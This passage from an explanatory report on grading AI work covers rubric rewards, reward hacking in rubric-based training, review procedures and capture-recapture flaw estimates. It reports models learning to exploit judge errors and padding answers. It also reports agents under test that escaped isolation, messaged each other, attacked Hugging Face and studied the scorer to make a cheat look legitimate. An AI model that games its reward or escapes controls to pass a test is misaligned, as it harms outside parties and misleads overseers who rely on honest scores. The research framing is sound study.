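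The 68% baseline shows that a single expert's yes or no is a noisy measurement. These maintainers know their projects as well as anyone does, yet they rejected nearly a third of the fixes that those projects had once accepted. They usually thought the work was close, rating the human fixes as about 90% of the way to a merge on average, and disagreed over the last details. An expert's full reading finds faults that no test covers, but a developer who replaced the tests with one expert's verdict would reject some good work because of that reviewer's taste.

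## When a model is trained on the rubric or seeks it out

Scoring a model with a rubric doesn't change the model. But developers also use rubric scores to train models, which changes what the models write later. A flaw that the rubric misses can then become more common with each round of training.

### How rubric scores become rewards

In reinforcement learning, a program adjusts a model to produce more of whatever has earned a high reward. For mathematics and code, the reward can come from an answer key. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, applied the method to open-ended questions in medicine and science, with a separate rubric for each question. The training repeats four steps:

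1. The model writes several answers to one question (16 in their experiments).
2. An LLM judge marks each answer against the criteria for that question.
3. A program turns the verdicts into a weighted score between 0 and 1 for each answer.
4. The program compares the scores and adjusts the model so that the higher-scoring answers become more likely and the lower-scoring ones less likely.

The last step uses an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). It gives each answer an advantage, which is the answer's score minus the group's average score, divided by the group's standard deviation. If four answers score 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6, their advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. A criterion that every answer meets, or that none meets, doesn't affect the advantages, so the model learns nothing from it.

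Dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies small differences. If the scores are 0.70, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.71, the last answer has an advantage of 1.73. Training reinforces it more strongly than the best answer in the first group, even though it scored only 0.01 higher than the others, perhaps because of an extra heading.

### Why a small gap can widen

Suppose a judge gives a little undeserved credit to answers that end by recommending a visit to the doctor. In a single evaluation, this hardly matters if every model ends that way about equally often. In training, though, the extra credit reinforces the recommendation at each step. If 2% of answers have it at first and each step multiplies the odds by 1.05, 73% have it after 100 steps. The same mistake by the judge then affects most of the answers it marks.

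In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) produced this effect on purpose. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on two sets of tasks and added a bonus to the judge's score whenever an answer had a chosen feature, such as certain words or praise for itself. They also recorded the score without the bonus. In six of eight combinations of task set and feature, the score with the bonus kept rising while the score without it levelled off or fell.

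The model exploited a feature sooner if good answers already tended to have it. On instruction-following tasks, the chosen words were slightly more common in successful answers, and the model began exploiting them around step 116. Self-praise was less common in successful answers, and the model didn't begin exploiting it until around step 478. Training on HealthBench with the self-praise bonus lowered the model's score from 42.8 to 36.1, while training without any bonus raised it to 47.4.

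The researchers counted any score above 0.5 as a success, so the bonus of 0.5 was probably much larger than the biases of an ordinary judge. The experiment is better evidence about how reward hacking develops than about how often it happens. The finding about timing is still bad news for rubric writers. Length, headings and disclaimers are common in good answers, so a model is likely to find them early in training.

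### When the judge is wrong

A rising rubric score can be misleading because the judge may mark criteria as met when they aren't, or because the rubric may omit something important even if the judge applies it correctly. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment designed to separate these two problems.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on 12,519 medical questions and, in separate runs, on 19,806 science questions. Language models had written the rubrics. In each subject, one run used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another used a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. At regular intervals, a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 marked the same answers with the same rubrics, so any difference between the panel's score and the training judge's score came from the judges. On a sample of answers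 from before training, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical verdicts and 76% of science verdicts, and the strong judge agreed on 92% of both.

To track judge error during training, Mahmoud and colleagues defined an exploitation rate:

exploitation rate = (weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel members reject) / (weight of all newly credited criteria)

A criterion is newly credited if the training judge marks it as met now but did not do so 25 training steps earlier. If a model gains credit for three criteria with weights of 5, 3 and 2, and the whole panel rejects the one with a weight of 3, the exploitation rate is 3/10, or 30%.

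Under the weak judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. By the end, the panel thought the model had not done most of what it had apparently just learned to do. Under the strong judge, the rate stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. When the model had 14 billion or 32 billion parameters instead of 7 billion, the rate under the weak judge again began near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

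The rise is more informative than the level. A judge whose verdicts vary at random will sometimes credit a criterion for the first time by mistake, so the rate would be above zero even if the model had learned nothing. But random variation would not make the weak judge's scores climb while the panel's levelled off, as happened in both subjects.

The figures for the strong judge are harder to interpret, because the panel was not clearly more accurate than that judge. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the panel's members and both judges with human experts' verdicts on other answers, using macro-F1, an accuracy measure that weights passes and fails equally. The panel's members scored between 79.4 and 81.3, and the strong judge scored 80.2 in medicine and 80.1 in science. When the panel rejected something the strong judge had credited, the panel may fairly often have been wrong. The evidence against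 the weak judge is firmer, because it scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science.

HealthBench, which uses physicians' rubrics and a different judge, provided an outside check on the medical runs. The score of the model trained with the weak judge rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then slipped to 0.277 by step 450. With the strong judge, the score reached 0.319 at step 350 and was still 0.316 at step 450. By this measure, training with the weak judge still improved the model overall, but the last 250 steps, more than half of the run, lowered the score.

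The 53,447 mistaken credits fell into three groups. In 36% of cases, the answer met only part of a criterion that asked for several things. In 35%, the judge credited something that the answer had implied or left unsupported, and in 29%, the answer was on the right topic but didn't make the precise claim. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions, so splitting criteria that join two requirements should help with either judge.

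### When the rubric is incomplete

To test the rubrics themselves, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the original model's answers to 500 questions with those of the model trained on medical questions with the strong judge. The panel's three models judged every pair of answers twice, once with the rubric and once without it. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they had the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't.

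The table gives the ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, from the judges who did not have the rubric. The last column is for HealthBench questions, which the model had not trained on.

| Quality | Original model | Trained model | Change on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.42 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −1.38 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −0.27 |
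| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | +0.03 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −0.24 |

The answers had grown from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. They covered more, and they were wordier and contained more mistakes.

The way the rubrics distributed weight may explain this. Presence-based criteria made up 90.2% of the weight and absence-based criteria 8.6%. The language model that sorted the criteria couldn't classify the rest. During training, the share of presence-based criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for absence-based criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Of all the kinds of criteria, those that ask for a safety disclaimer gained the most, rising from 25.6% to 60.4%.

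The model gained 14.9% of 90.2, or 13.4 points out of 100, on the presence-based criteria. If it had given up every absence-based point it started with, it would have lost 51.6% of 8.6, or 4.4 points. The gain from adding material was therefore about three times the most it could have lost on accuracy and restraint.

This explanation rests on correlations. When the answers to a question met more presence-based criteria, they also tended to be longer and to contain more claims, including more false ones. The proportion of false claims did not change with the number of criteria met. So the model may have become less accurate mainly by saying more, rather than by getting worse at medicine. Mahmoud and colleagues did not change the weights and retrain the model, which would have tested the cause directly. They also ran each training setup only once.

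They think the milder results on HealthBench are consistent with its more balanced rubrics, in which presence-based criteria make up 76.1% of the weight. That balance can't explain the smaller drop in the table, because the model had trained on the other rubrics and these judges saw neither set. The difference more likely comes from the questions, since the answers to HealthBench questions grew by only two-thirds.

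The judges working "without the rubric" still used a short general rubric. They rated five named qualities, and their instructions told them to score a long list with several errors below a short, fully accurate answer. They also scored factual correctness by counting errors, so a longer answer could lose points even if each sentence was as reliable as before. Many readers would agree with those instructions, but the 78.4% then comes from a rubric that tended to penalize exactly what the training had encouraged. No human readers checked which judgments were right.

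### Comparing the remedies

Developers can try to prevent reward hacking by changing the judge, the criteria or how the criteria affect the reward. Only some of these changes can deal with a flaw the rubric's author didn't expect.

| Remedy | What changes | Can it deal with a flaw that no criterion covers? |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger judge | The model that applies the rubric | No |
| Penalties | New criteria for known faults | Only after somebody names the fault |
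| Random dropping | The criteria that count at each step | No |
| Revision during training | Criteria, as the model's answers change | Yes, if somebody notices the flaw |
| Repair before training | Criteria, after attempts to cheat them | Yes, if an attempt exposes the flaw |

Using a stronger judge has the clearest measured benefit. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical runs, overall quality, as rated without the rubric, also fell less with the stronger judge, by 0.95 points instead of 2.26. The main obstacle is cost, because a judge has to mark every answer at every step, and the strong judge in a study of random dropping cost 20 times as much per token as GPT-4o-mini.

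Penalties address the imbalance of weights directly. Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) used a similar fix in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*. Early on, models trained on the checklists sometimes wrote an overview of the answer instead of the answer, so the researchers added a criterion with the maximum weight to every checklist. It required a direct response without unnecessary material and in a suitable tone. They don't report how much this helped.

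The judge must also be able to apply the penalty. GPT-4.1 caught only 31% of wrong doses when it had a criterion for them, and a model in training would learn which errors go unpunished. A criterion such as "contains no incorrect statements" deducts the same amount for one false claim as for ten, so an answer that already has one error can add more claims without risking a further penalty. Penalizing each error separately would avoid this but would give the judge more work.

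Randomly dropping criteria from a rubric borrows an idea from the training of neural networks. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) removed a random 30% or 50% of each rubric's criteria at every training step. They used the same selection for all 16 answers to a question so that the scores stayed comparable. A model that learns to open every answer with a neat summary to satisfy "well organised" then gets no reward for it when that criterion is missing. GPT-4o-mini judged answers during training, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the stronger and more expensive judge, marked answers to questions from two other benchmarks. The table gives the results for a model with 8 billion parameters, where "late" is the average over steps 400 to 600.

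| Criteria dropped | Medicine, peak | Medicine, late | Science, peak | Science, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropping criteria slowed the decline but did not stop it. In science, stopping at the peak without dropping any criteria would have produced a model about ten points better than the late models trained with dropping. The method is therefore most useful to developers who can't tell when to stop training. Each setup had only one run. The study also shares one researcher with Mahmoud and colleagues, so it isn't a fully independent confirmation of their results.

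Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If two criteria require the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, both are dropped only 25% of the time. Yang, Guo and colleagues got better results by grouping similar criteria and dropping each group as a unit. Giving more weight instead to the criteria on which answers differed most led to a lower score in medicine late in training (27.0) than making no change.

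Deciding when to stop training normally requires an expensive judge, but Mahmoud and colleagues found a cheaper signal. They showed the model the rubric, had it write ten answers to each question, and calculated how likely the same model would be to write those answers without the rubric. That likelihood rises as the model learns to do what the rubric requires. In all four runs, it peaked within 100 training steps of the peak in the panel's score, whereas the training judge's score peaked at or near the end. However, the likelihood can't show what the rubric leaves out, because the model wrote the ten answers to fit the rubric.

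Revising the rubric during training could deal with new faults as they appear. A person or another model reads the current answers and adds criteria for whatever has gone wrong, much as human graders change their criteria as they see more work. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, warn that if the rubric and the model change together, they can form a feedback loop in which the criteria drift from their purpose. A fixed set of answers with expert scores would help detect this drift, as it does with human raters.

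The last remedy is to look for gaps in the rubric before training starts. In *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), one model tries to write a bad answer that gets full marks. For a question about the capital of France, the answer might be that the capital is Paris and that France is in Asia. If a second model confirms that the flaw is serious, a third revises the rubric until the answer loses marks, and a reviewer checks that the other valid criteria remain. The cycle runs for up to seven rounds.

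Averaged over nine test sets, the repaired rubrics picked the better of two answers 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the originals. Accuracy was only 71.7% when the attacking model described possible flaws instead of writing actual bad answers. The repaired rubrics were hardly longer than the originals, so most of the gain came from better criteria.

Models trained on repaired rubrics also did best in 13 of 15 comparisons, though often by a small margin. One small model's length-adjusted win rate against a standard opponent rose from 15.6% to 24.3%, compared with 18.2% for unrepaired rubrics and 22.8% for the best rival method. Yang, Zhang and colleagues call this indirect evidence of less reward hacking, which is fair because they did not track how the model's behaviour changed during training. A flaw that none of the models involved detects would also survive every round.

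A developer with a limited budget should probably start with a good judge and repaired rubrics, and stop training when an independent score stops rising. Dropping criteria is also worth doing because it costs almost nothing, but relying on it alone would be a mistake.

### The case for rubric rewards

Faulty as they are, rubric rewards may still beat the alternatives. A developer who gives them up for open-ended questions needs some other reward, and the usual choice is an overall score from a judge. Gunjal and colleagues compared several methods of training the same small model, with these results on 1,000 HealthBench questions:

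| Training method | Score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Overall score from the judge | 23.9% |
| Overall score, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric that physicians wrote | 34.8% |
| Rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Compared with using overall scores, using either a reference answer or a rubric improved the result by about eight points, and using a rubric based on a reference improved it by twelve. In all three rubric methods, the judge read the criteria and then gave a single mark out of ten. In the main experiments, this worked better than adding up separate verdicts, which fits the clinical evidence that a list of criteria and an overall judgment can work together. Rubrics that a model wrote from references did as well as the physicians' own, much better than generated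 rubrics did in RubricBench.

GPT-4o-mini provided both the rewards and the final scores, which weakens this evidence. It was the weak judge in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment, where it gave credit for a great deal that the panel rejected, so some of the improvement may be undeserved. A second test, GPQA-Diamond, avoids this problem because it consists of multiple-choice science questions with an answer key. Training on rubrics raised accuracy on it by up to 7% relative to training on overall scores, which is a small gain.

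Viswanathan and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison of training with and without a checklist. They had small models answer each instruction, used a larger model to list the ways an answer could fail, and turned the list into a checklist. A judge then used the checklist to score two answers from the model in training, which learned to prefer the higher-scoring one. This raised the model's score on InFoBench, a test of following detailed instructions, from 78.1 to 84.1. Training with the same judge but no checklist lowered the score from 78.1 to 76.1.

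The checklist method was also the only one to improve scores on all five benchmarks. The other methods included reward models, which learn from examples of people's preferences to give an answer a single score. Training with one reward model gave much better results on AlpacaEval, a test of general conversation, but made the model worse at following precise instructions. The model also had less opportunity to exploit the checklists than under GRPO, because it wrote all its answers before training began and could not keep adapting them to the judge.

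These results don't contradict Mahmoud and colleagues, who compared a trained model with its original and did not train on overall scores. A rubric can be the best reward available and still make a model worse at whatever the rubric leaves out. To find out whether that happens more with rubrics than with other rewards, researchers would need human readers to compare the work of models from each kind of training without seeing any rubric. Where part of a task has a definite answer, developers can use both an answer key and a rubric, and one study in Chen and colleagues' survey found that this combination worked better than either alone.

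### Agents that looked for the scoring method

In training, a model adapts to the scoring method without seeing it. A capable agent can also search for it. In July 2026, several models that OpenAI was testing broke out of the test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as Forlini reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

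METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a test that gave each agent a piece of software to break into and a hidden string of data to retrieve as proof of success. Some of the tasks were impossible, which the test's developers had not intended. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Most of the agents that started looking for ways to cheat had impossible tasks.

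Within four hours, the agents had a way to produce the correct string for any task in the test without doing the task, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a summary by one of the investigators (Greenblatt, 2026). But they had read a public paper about the test and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the string. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had not set up any such check, and the cheat would have worked.

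So the agents put most of their effort into learning how the scorer worked and making a cheat look legitimate. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to understand the scorer, although some also wanted solutions to their own tasks. Greenblatt adds that the agents were targeting the automated scoring and rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

METR had six days on OpenAI's premises and more than 1,000 long records to examine, and it delegated much of the reading to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable. Its broad account is probably sound, but the counts are approximate. METR also did not establish why the agents it was investigating focused so much on the score, though training that rewards high scores is an obvious possible cause.

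The impossible tasks matter as much to evaluation designers as the agents' persistence. A faulty answer key makes a good model look bad, and it also leaves a capable agent with only dishonest ways to succeed. An evaluation could let agents report that a task is impossible and give them credit when they are right.

### Publishing criteria or keeping them secret

The agents' search raises the question of how much of the rubric a developer should reveal. Researchers don't seem to have directly compared published criteria with secret ones, so the answer has to come from indirect evidence.

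Hiding a rubric from a model does little to prevent the model from exploiting it if the rubric determines the rewards. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment, the model saw only the questions, but it still learned enough from the rewards to exploit the rubric.

Keeping the rubric secret makes a large difference in an evaluation. Mahmoud and colleagues also put the medical rubrics into the original model's instructions and told it to follow them closely. The panel scored its answers 0.75, compared with 0.25 without the rubrics. Training with the weak judge never raised the score above 0.38. A model that has seen a test's rubric can therefore triple its score without any training, which would badly mislead anyone comparing it with other models.

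Publishing grading materials lets outsiders find mistakes in them. Japanese physicians could correct the rubric for chest pain because they could read it, and engineers found the faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified by reading them. A secret rubric with the same faults could mislead people for years. Anyone affected by the results, including the models' developers, also has a reasonable claim to know the grading criteria.

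The July incident supports both sides. The public description of the test discouraged the agents from submitting the obvious cheat, even though nobody was enforcing the rule. But the agents didn't know how the rule worked in practice, and they went to great lengths to find out. More secrecy might have made them search harder, while with full disclosure they would have known that the obvious cheat was safe.

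A sensible compromise is to publish the general standards, the scoring formula and some worked examples, and to keep the criteria for individual test questions private. Outside experts can review these criteria under an agreement not to share them. The developer should say plainly which methods are forbidden, enforce the rule, and store the scorer and its keys on systems that the agents cannot reach. Once a set of questions is no longer in use, publishing it lets others check the old results.

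Even a secret set of questions becomes less reliable as a developer keeps using it to choose between models. Suppose a developer scores 20 equally good versions of a model, keeps the one with the highest score, and the random error in each score has a standard deviation of one point. The chosen version will look about 1.9 points better than it is, even though no model has seen the criteria. A developer who wants an unbiased final score should use one set of questions to choose the version and another to score it.

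## Combining guided and unguided review, and testing for blind spots

A rubric or reference solution can supply knowledge, but an evaluator can't unread it. Someone who wants both an open-minded judgement and a well-informed one has to make the open-minded judgement first.

### A procedure in five steps

1. The evaluator reads the task and the work with no aids, writes down an overall score and a list of flaws, and submits both. Later steps can add to this record but can't change it.
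2. The evaluator opens the rubric and gives a verdict on each criterion.
3. The evaluator opens the reference solution, if there is one, and gives a reason for every verdict that changes.
4. At any stage, the evaluator can enter a flaw that no criterion covers in a separate field, saying where it is, why it matters and how serious it is.
5. If a second person confirms that an unlisted flaw is serious, the work fails, whatever its rubric score.

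Under this procedure, a drug briefing that cites an invented trial could still get full marks on the rubric, but it wouldn't pass if anyone noticed that the trial was invented.

No study has tested the whole sequence, and some of the steps rest on reasoning alone.

| Step | What supports it |
|---|---|
| Judge without aids first | An experiment on school essays, and tests in which earlier verdicts swayed LLM judges |
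| Rubric before reference | Reasoning alone |
| Separate field for unlisted flaws | METR's code reviewers used such a heading, but nobody compared forms with and without it |
| Serious flaw overrides the score | Reasoning alone |

The evaluator sees the reference last because it is the most specific aid, and an evaluator who has seen it may treat every difference from it as a mistake. If the rubric already contains the reference's facts, it hardly matters which of the two the evaluator sees first.

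The order of guided and unguided review matters less for LLM judges, because a developer can send the same work in two separate requests, one with the rubric and one without, so that neither verdict can influence the other. Someone then has to merge the two lists of flaws. For human evaluators, the main drawback is the extra reading. If that is too much to do for everything, a developer could ask for an unaided judgement on a random tenth of the work.

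### Whether the first score affects the second

The best evidence on order comes from *The Effect of Scoring Order* (Singer and LeMahieu, 2011). Teachers scored 257 essays from the National Writing Project's scoring event, written by pupils aged about 11 to 14. They gave each essay an overall score and scores on six traits, all from 1 to 6. One group gave the overall score first, and another scored the traits first. Three months later, other teachers scored the same essays, giving either the overall score or the trait scores but not both.

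| Order | Overall score | Average of the six traits | Ideas | Conventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score first | 2.77 | 2.86 | 2.89 | 2.90 |
| Traits first | 3.00 | 3.11 | 3.22 | 2.93 |
| Only one kind of score | 2.79 | 2.81 | 2.88 | 2.90 |

When teachers gave the overall score before the trait scores, it was almost the same as when they gave only an overall score. When they gave it after the trait scores, it was about 0.2 points higher. Singer and LeMahieu conclude that overall scoring should come first. They suggest that teachers scoring trait by trait may look for evidence of accomplishment on each trait and give the pupil the benefit of the doubt when an essay falls between two scores.

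The table contains a problem for that explanation. Teachers who scored the traits first gave higher trait scores than teachers who scored only the traits, by 0.34 points for ideas. Neither group had given any earlier score, so the order can't account for the gap. Only six teachers scored the traits first, and they may simply have been lenient. The statistical tests treated the 257 essays as the sample, so they say little about whether another six teachers would have done the same. The experiment is therefore fairly good evidence that an overall score given first is undisturbed by the scoring that follows, and weak evidence that a list of criteria distorts an overall score given afterwards. (For the surgeons who rated residents, completing a checklist first made little difference.)

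Conventions, which covers spelling, grammar and punctuation, was the only trait with no significant difference between the groups, and it is the trait that depends most on finding errors. This is only weak evidence that order doesn't affect error-finding, because teachers hardly need a rubric to notice a misspelling, and all of these errors were on the list.

Seeing earlier verdicts is a clearer danger to reviewers than seeing earlier criteria. GPT-4.1 corrected about half as many of another model's mistakes when it could see the wrong label than when it could not. Zhang, Lu and Zhu (2025), in *DOCUEVAL*, describe a tool that guards against this by making reviewers finish their own evaluation of a document before it shows them the AI's alongside. They demonstrated the tool on one research paper but did not test whether the delay improves anyone's judgement.

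### Recognising an error without changing the score

In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) tested how experts respond to a fallible aid that they see only after making their own judgements. The aid was EduPanel, an LLM judge for teaching videos. Twelve people with teaching experience first rated 12 videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw EduPanel's ratings and reasons, said how much they agreed with each one, and could revise their own ratings.

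The researchers had replaced some of EduPanel's ratings with false ones that were at least two points away from the originals. After they discarded doubtful cases, 26 planted errors remained, 9 too generous and 17 too harsh. The experts knew that the assistant could be wrong but not that anyone had changed its ratings.

An error counted as caught if the expert gave the altered rating an agreement score of 1 or 2 out of 5. By that measure, the experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly rejected 10% of EduPanel's sound ratings. They caught 29% of the errors that were off by two points and 55% of those off by four.

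But they changed their own scores only 21% of the time when they saw a planted error, hardly more than the 17% for sound ratings. Keeping a score is often right, since an expert who has already rated a video correctly should ignore a false rating. If the form had asked only for final scores, though, most of the errors that the experts recognised would not have shown up in the results, and the developer would not have learned that the judge was faulty. A review form should therefore ask directly whether the aid is wrong.

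The experts' average error on untampered ratings fell from 0.87 to 0.73 after they saw EduPanel's ratings. This improvement is uncertain because no group rated the videos a second time without the AI, and the researcher who set the correct ratings had read the AI's comments. Measured against the experts' own first ratings, the improvement was between 0.05 and 0.10.

One case does show why unaided judgement isn't enough. A video on cell division placed the copying of DNA in the wrong phase. EduPanel flagged the mistake, but all 12 experts had accepted the explanation as essentially correct, including one who said they lacked the knowledge to judge it.

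The detection figures also show why the fifth step needs a second person. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 answers contain a serious flaw the rubric doesn't list, and that evaluators notice such flaws as often as these experts caught planted errors, with the same rate of false alarms. They would fail 22 flawed answers and 95 sound ones, so about four in five overrides would be mistakes. A second reader who sees the stated reason can reject most of the mistaken overrides, but must reread 117 answers. The developer should report overrides separately from the rubric score. Unlisted flaws that keep recurring are candidates for new criteria.

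### Designing a planted-error test

A test for blind spots compares evaluators who have the rubric with evaluators who don't, as in the example of the invented trial. It should include both flaws that the rubric covers and flaws that it doesn't. Comparing only how often evaluators catch each kind of flaw would be misleading, because the uncovered flaws might be harder to see even without the rubric.

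One solution is to write two rubrics. Experts plant errors without seeing either rubric, and the developer sorts the errors into sets A and B. Rubric A covers only the errors in set A, rubric B covers only those in set B, and the rubrics are otherwise the same. The developer then assigns evaluators at random to rubric A, rubric B or no rubric. Each error is therefore covered by one group's rubric and missing from another's. The results below are invented.

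| Group | Found flaws in set A | Found flaws in set B | False alarms on clean work |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rubric | 40% | 44% | 8% |
| Rubric A | 70% | 30% | 12% |
| Rubric B | 26% | 72% | 12% |

Averaged over the two sets, evaluators found 42% of the flaws without a rubric. With one, they found 71% of the flaws it covered and 28% of those it didn't. The rubric therefore raised detection by 29 percentage points for covered flaws and lowered it by 14 for the rest. If a share c of the flaws in real work is covered, the rubric helps overall when 29c > 14(1 − c), or when c is above about a third. A developer can estimate c from flaws found in past work. If the uncovered flaws are more dangerous, the rubric needs higher coverage to be worthwhile.

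Several details decide whether the figures mean anything:

- Evaluators in every group should have the same time and the same instruction to report anything that would matter to a user. Otherwise, the test measures the instructions.
- No evaluator should see both the clean and the altered version of a piece of work.
- Someone who doesn't know which group an evaluator was in should decide whether each comment identifies the planted flaw. A low score with the wrong reason doesn't count.
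- Experts should check the clean work too, because a "false alarm" may be a real error that nobody planted.

The test can add groups, such as one with a reference solution and one that follows the full procedure. Detecting a fall from 40% to 25% with 80% probability takes about 150 judgments per group, and more if they all come from the same few evaluators or flaws. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) tests AI reviewers on research manuscripts, and its analysis groups results by error so that many verdicts on one easy error aren't counted as independent evidence.

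Evaluators should not learn how many errors to expect. For a dataset of medical answers in *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) told clinicians partway through that the model did badly on these questions. One clinician, who worked on the whole set, then agreed with the model on 58% of questions, down from 69%, and matched the answer key more often. The other clinicians' agreement with the model didn't change. The questions after the warning were different from those before it, so the warning may not have caused the drop. But it could have, so a test of ordinary vigilance shouldn't include one.

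Detection rates for planted errors probably overstate how well reviewers find real ones. Software engineers have planted bugs since the early 1970s to estimate how many real ones their testing misses. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (2001), Briand, El-Emam and colleagues cite the objection that planted bugs are much easier to find than natural ones. This problem affects the rates themselves more than comparisons between groups, because every group faces the same errors.

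### Estimating how many flaws nobody found

Planted errors test the evaluators. Another method, capture-recapture, estimates how many natural flaws remain in a piece of work. Biologists use it to count animals. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and later check what share of a second catch is marked.

Suppose one reviewer finds 12 flaws in a report, another finds 10, and 6 are on both lists.

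| | Second reviewer found it | Second reviewer missed it |
|---|---|---|
| First reviewer found it | 6 | 6 |
| First reviewer missed it | 4 | Unknown |

The first reviewer found 6 of the 10 flaws that the second reviewer found, or 60%. If the first reviewer also found 60% of all the flaws, then the 12 flaws they found imply a total of 12 / 0.6 = 20. The second reviewer found 4 flaws that the first missed, so together they found 12 + 4 = 16, and an estimated 4 remain undiscovered.

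For numbers this small, statisticians prefer Chapman's version of the formula, (12 + 1)(10 + 1)/(6 + 1) − 1, which gives 19.4. It also works when the lists have no flaws in common, where the simple formula would divide by zero. The standard error is about 3, so the true total could plausibly be between the 16 flaws already found and about 25.

The calculation assumes that the reviewers work independently and that all flaws are equally easy to find. A shared rubric undermines both assumptions. If the report has 30 flaws, and the rubric leads both reviewers toward the same 20 and away from the other 10, their lists could still be exactly those in the table. The estimate would then still be 20, because it includes only the flaws that the reviewers had some chance of finding.

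A rubric seldom hides flaws completely, but making some much harder to find than others is enough to cause problems. In *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999) simulated thousands of inspections of a program with 30 defects. In the cases below, each inspector had a 72% chance of finding an easy defect and an 8% chance of finding a hard one. The simulation had no rubric, but a shared list might create a similar gap between the defects on it and those it leaves out.

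| Defects in the program | Average number found by the pair | Median estimate (Chapman) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 easy | 28 | 30 |
| 20 easy, 10 hard | 20 | 22 |
| 10 easy, 20 hard | 12 | 14 |

In the last row, the estimate is about 2 remaining defects, but 18 remain. The estimate is too low because the two inspectors find mostly the same defects, and the formula interprets a large overlap as a sign that few defects were missed.

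Other mistakes push the estimate up. If each reviewer's list includes two false alarms that the other's doesn't, removing them leaves 10 and 8 entries with 6 in common, and the estimate falls from 20 to about 13. The estimate is also too high when reviewers describe the same flaw so differently that nobody matches the two entries. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) calculates that if one list is complete and correct but only 80% of the entries on the other are real, the estimate is 25% too high. Reviewers with entirely different specialisms also inflate the estimate, because their lists barely overlap even if each is thorough.

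These errors can cancel out, but there is no reason to expect them to. Two people should therefore check and match the flaws before anyone does the arithmetic. The best lists to use are the ones the reviewers wrote in the first step of the procedure, before either of them saw the rubric.

Even those may not be independent if both reviewers are AI models. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) compared the limitations that models and human experts identified in papers on microbes and cancer. The models tended to name the same limitations, while the experts named different, complementary ones. Two models may therefore produce matching lists and both miss limitations that a second expert would have noticed.

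### The record in software inspection

Engineers at Bell Labs began applying capture-recapture to inspections of software designs in the early 1990s. They didn't know how many defects the designs contained, so they could only ask the inspectors whether the estimates seemed plausible.

Briand and colleagues ran a better check, using inspections of eight requirements documents by software professionals at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center. Each document had 15 to 29 known defects, and six to eight people had read it independently. From these records, the researchers formed every possible team of two to six readers and compared six estimators' results with the true defect counts.

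The estimates were generally too low. With two or three inspectors, no method met the researchers' standard, which required a typical error within 20% and no extreme overestimates. The best method for three inspectors still fell short by 27%. With four or more, the best methods were those that allow for some defects being harder to find than others, and the researchers recommended one of these, the jackknife. A later review by Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, found that most evaluations favoured the same method, but that there was little experience of using it in practice.

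El-Emam and Laitenberger defend estimates from two inspectors by arguing that a manager only has to decide whether to inspect again. Suppose the rule is to repeat any inspection that found less than 57% of the defects. If a pair finds 20 out of 30 defects and the method estimates a total of 24, the manager believes they found 83% when they found 67%. Both figures are above 57%, so the manager still correctly decides not to repeat the inspection. In their simulations, Chapman's formula led to better decisions than the usual practice of never inspecting again.

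That is a low bar, and an estimate that is too low always makes flawed work more likely to pass. For AI evaluation, it is safest to treat an estimate of many unseen flaws as a good reason to look again, once someone has removed the false alarms, and an estimate of none as weak evidence that the work is sound, especially if the reviewers shared a rubric. Asking reviewers what share of the defects they think they found may also work. Briand and colleagues mention a study in which inspectors guessed this share, and their median error was zero.

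### Judging work that has no key

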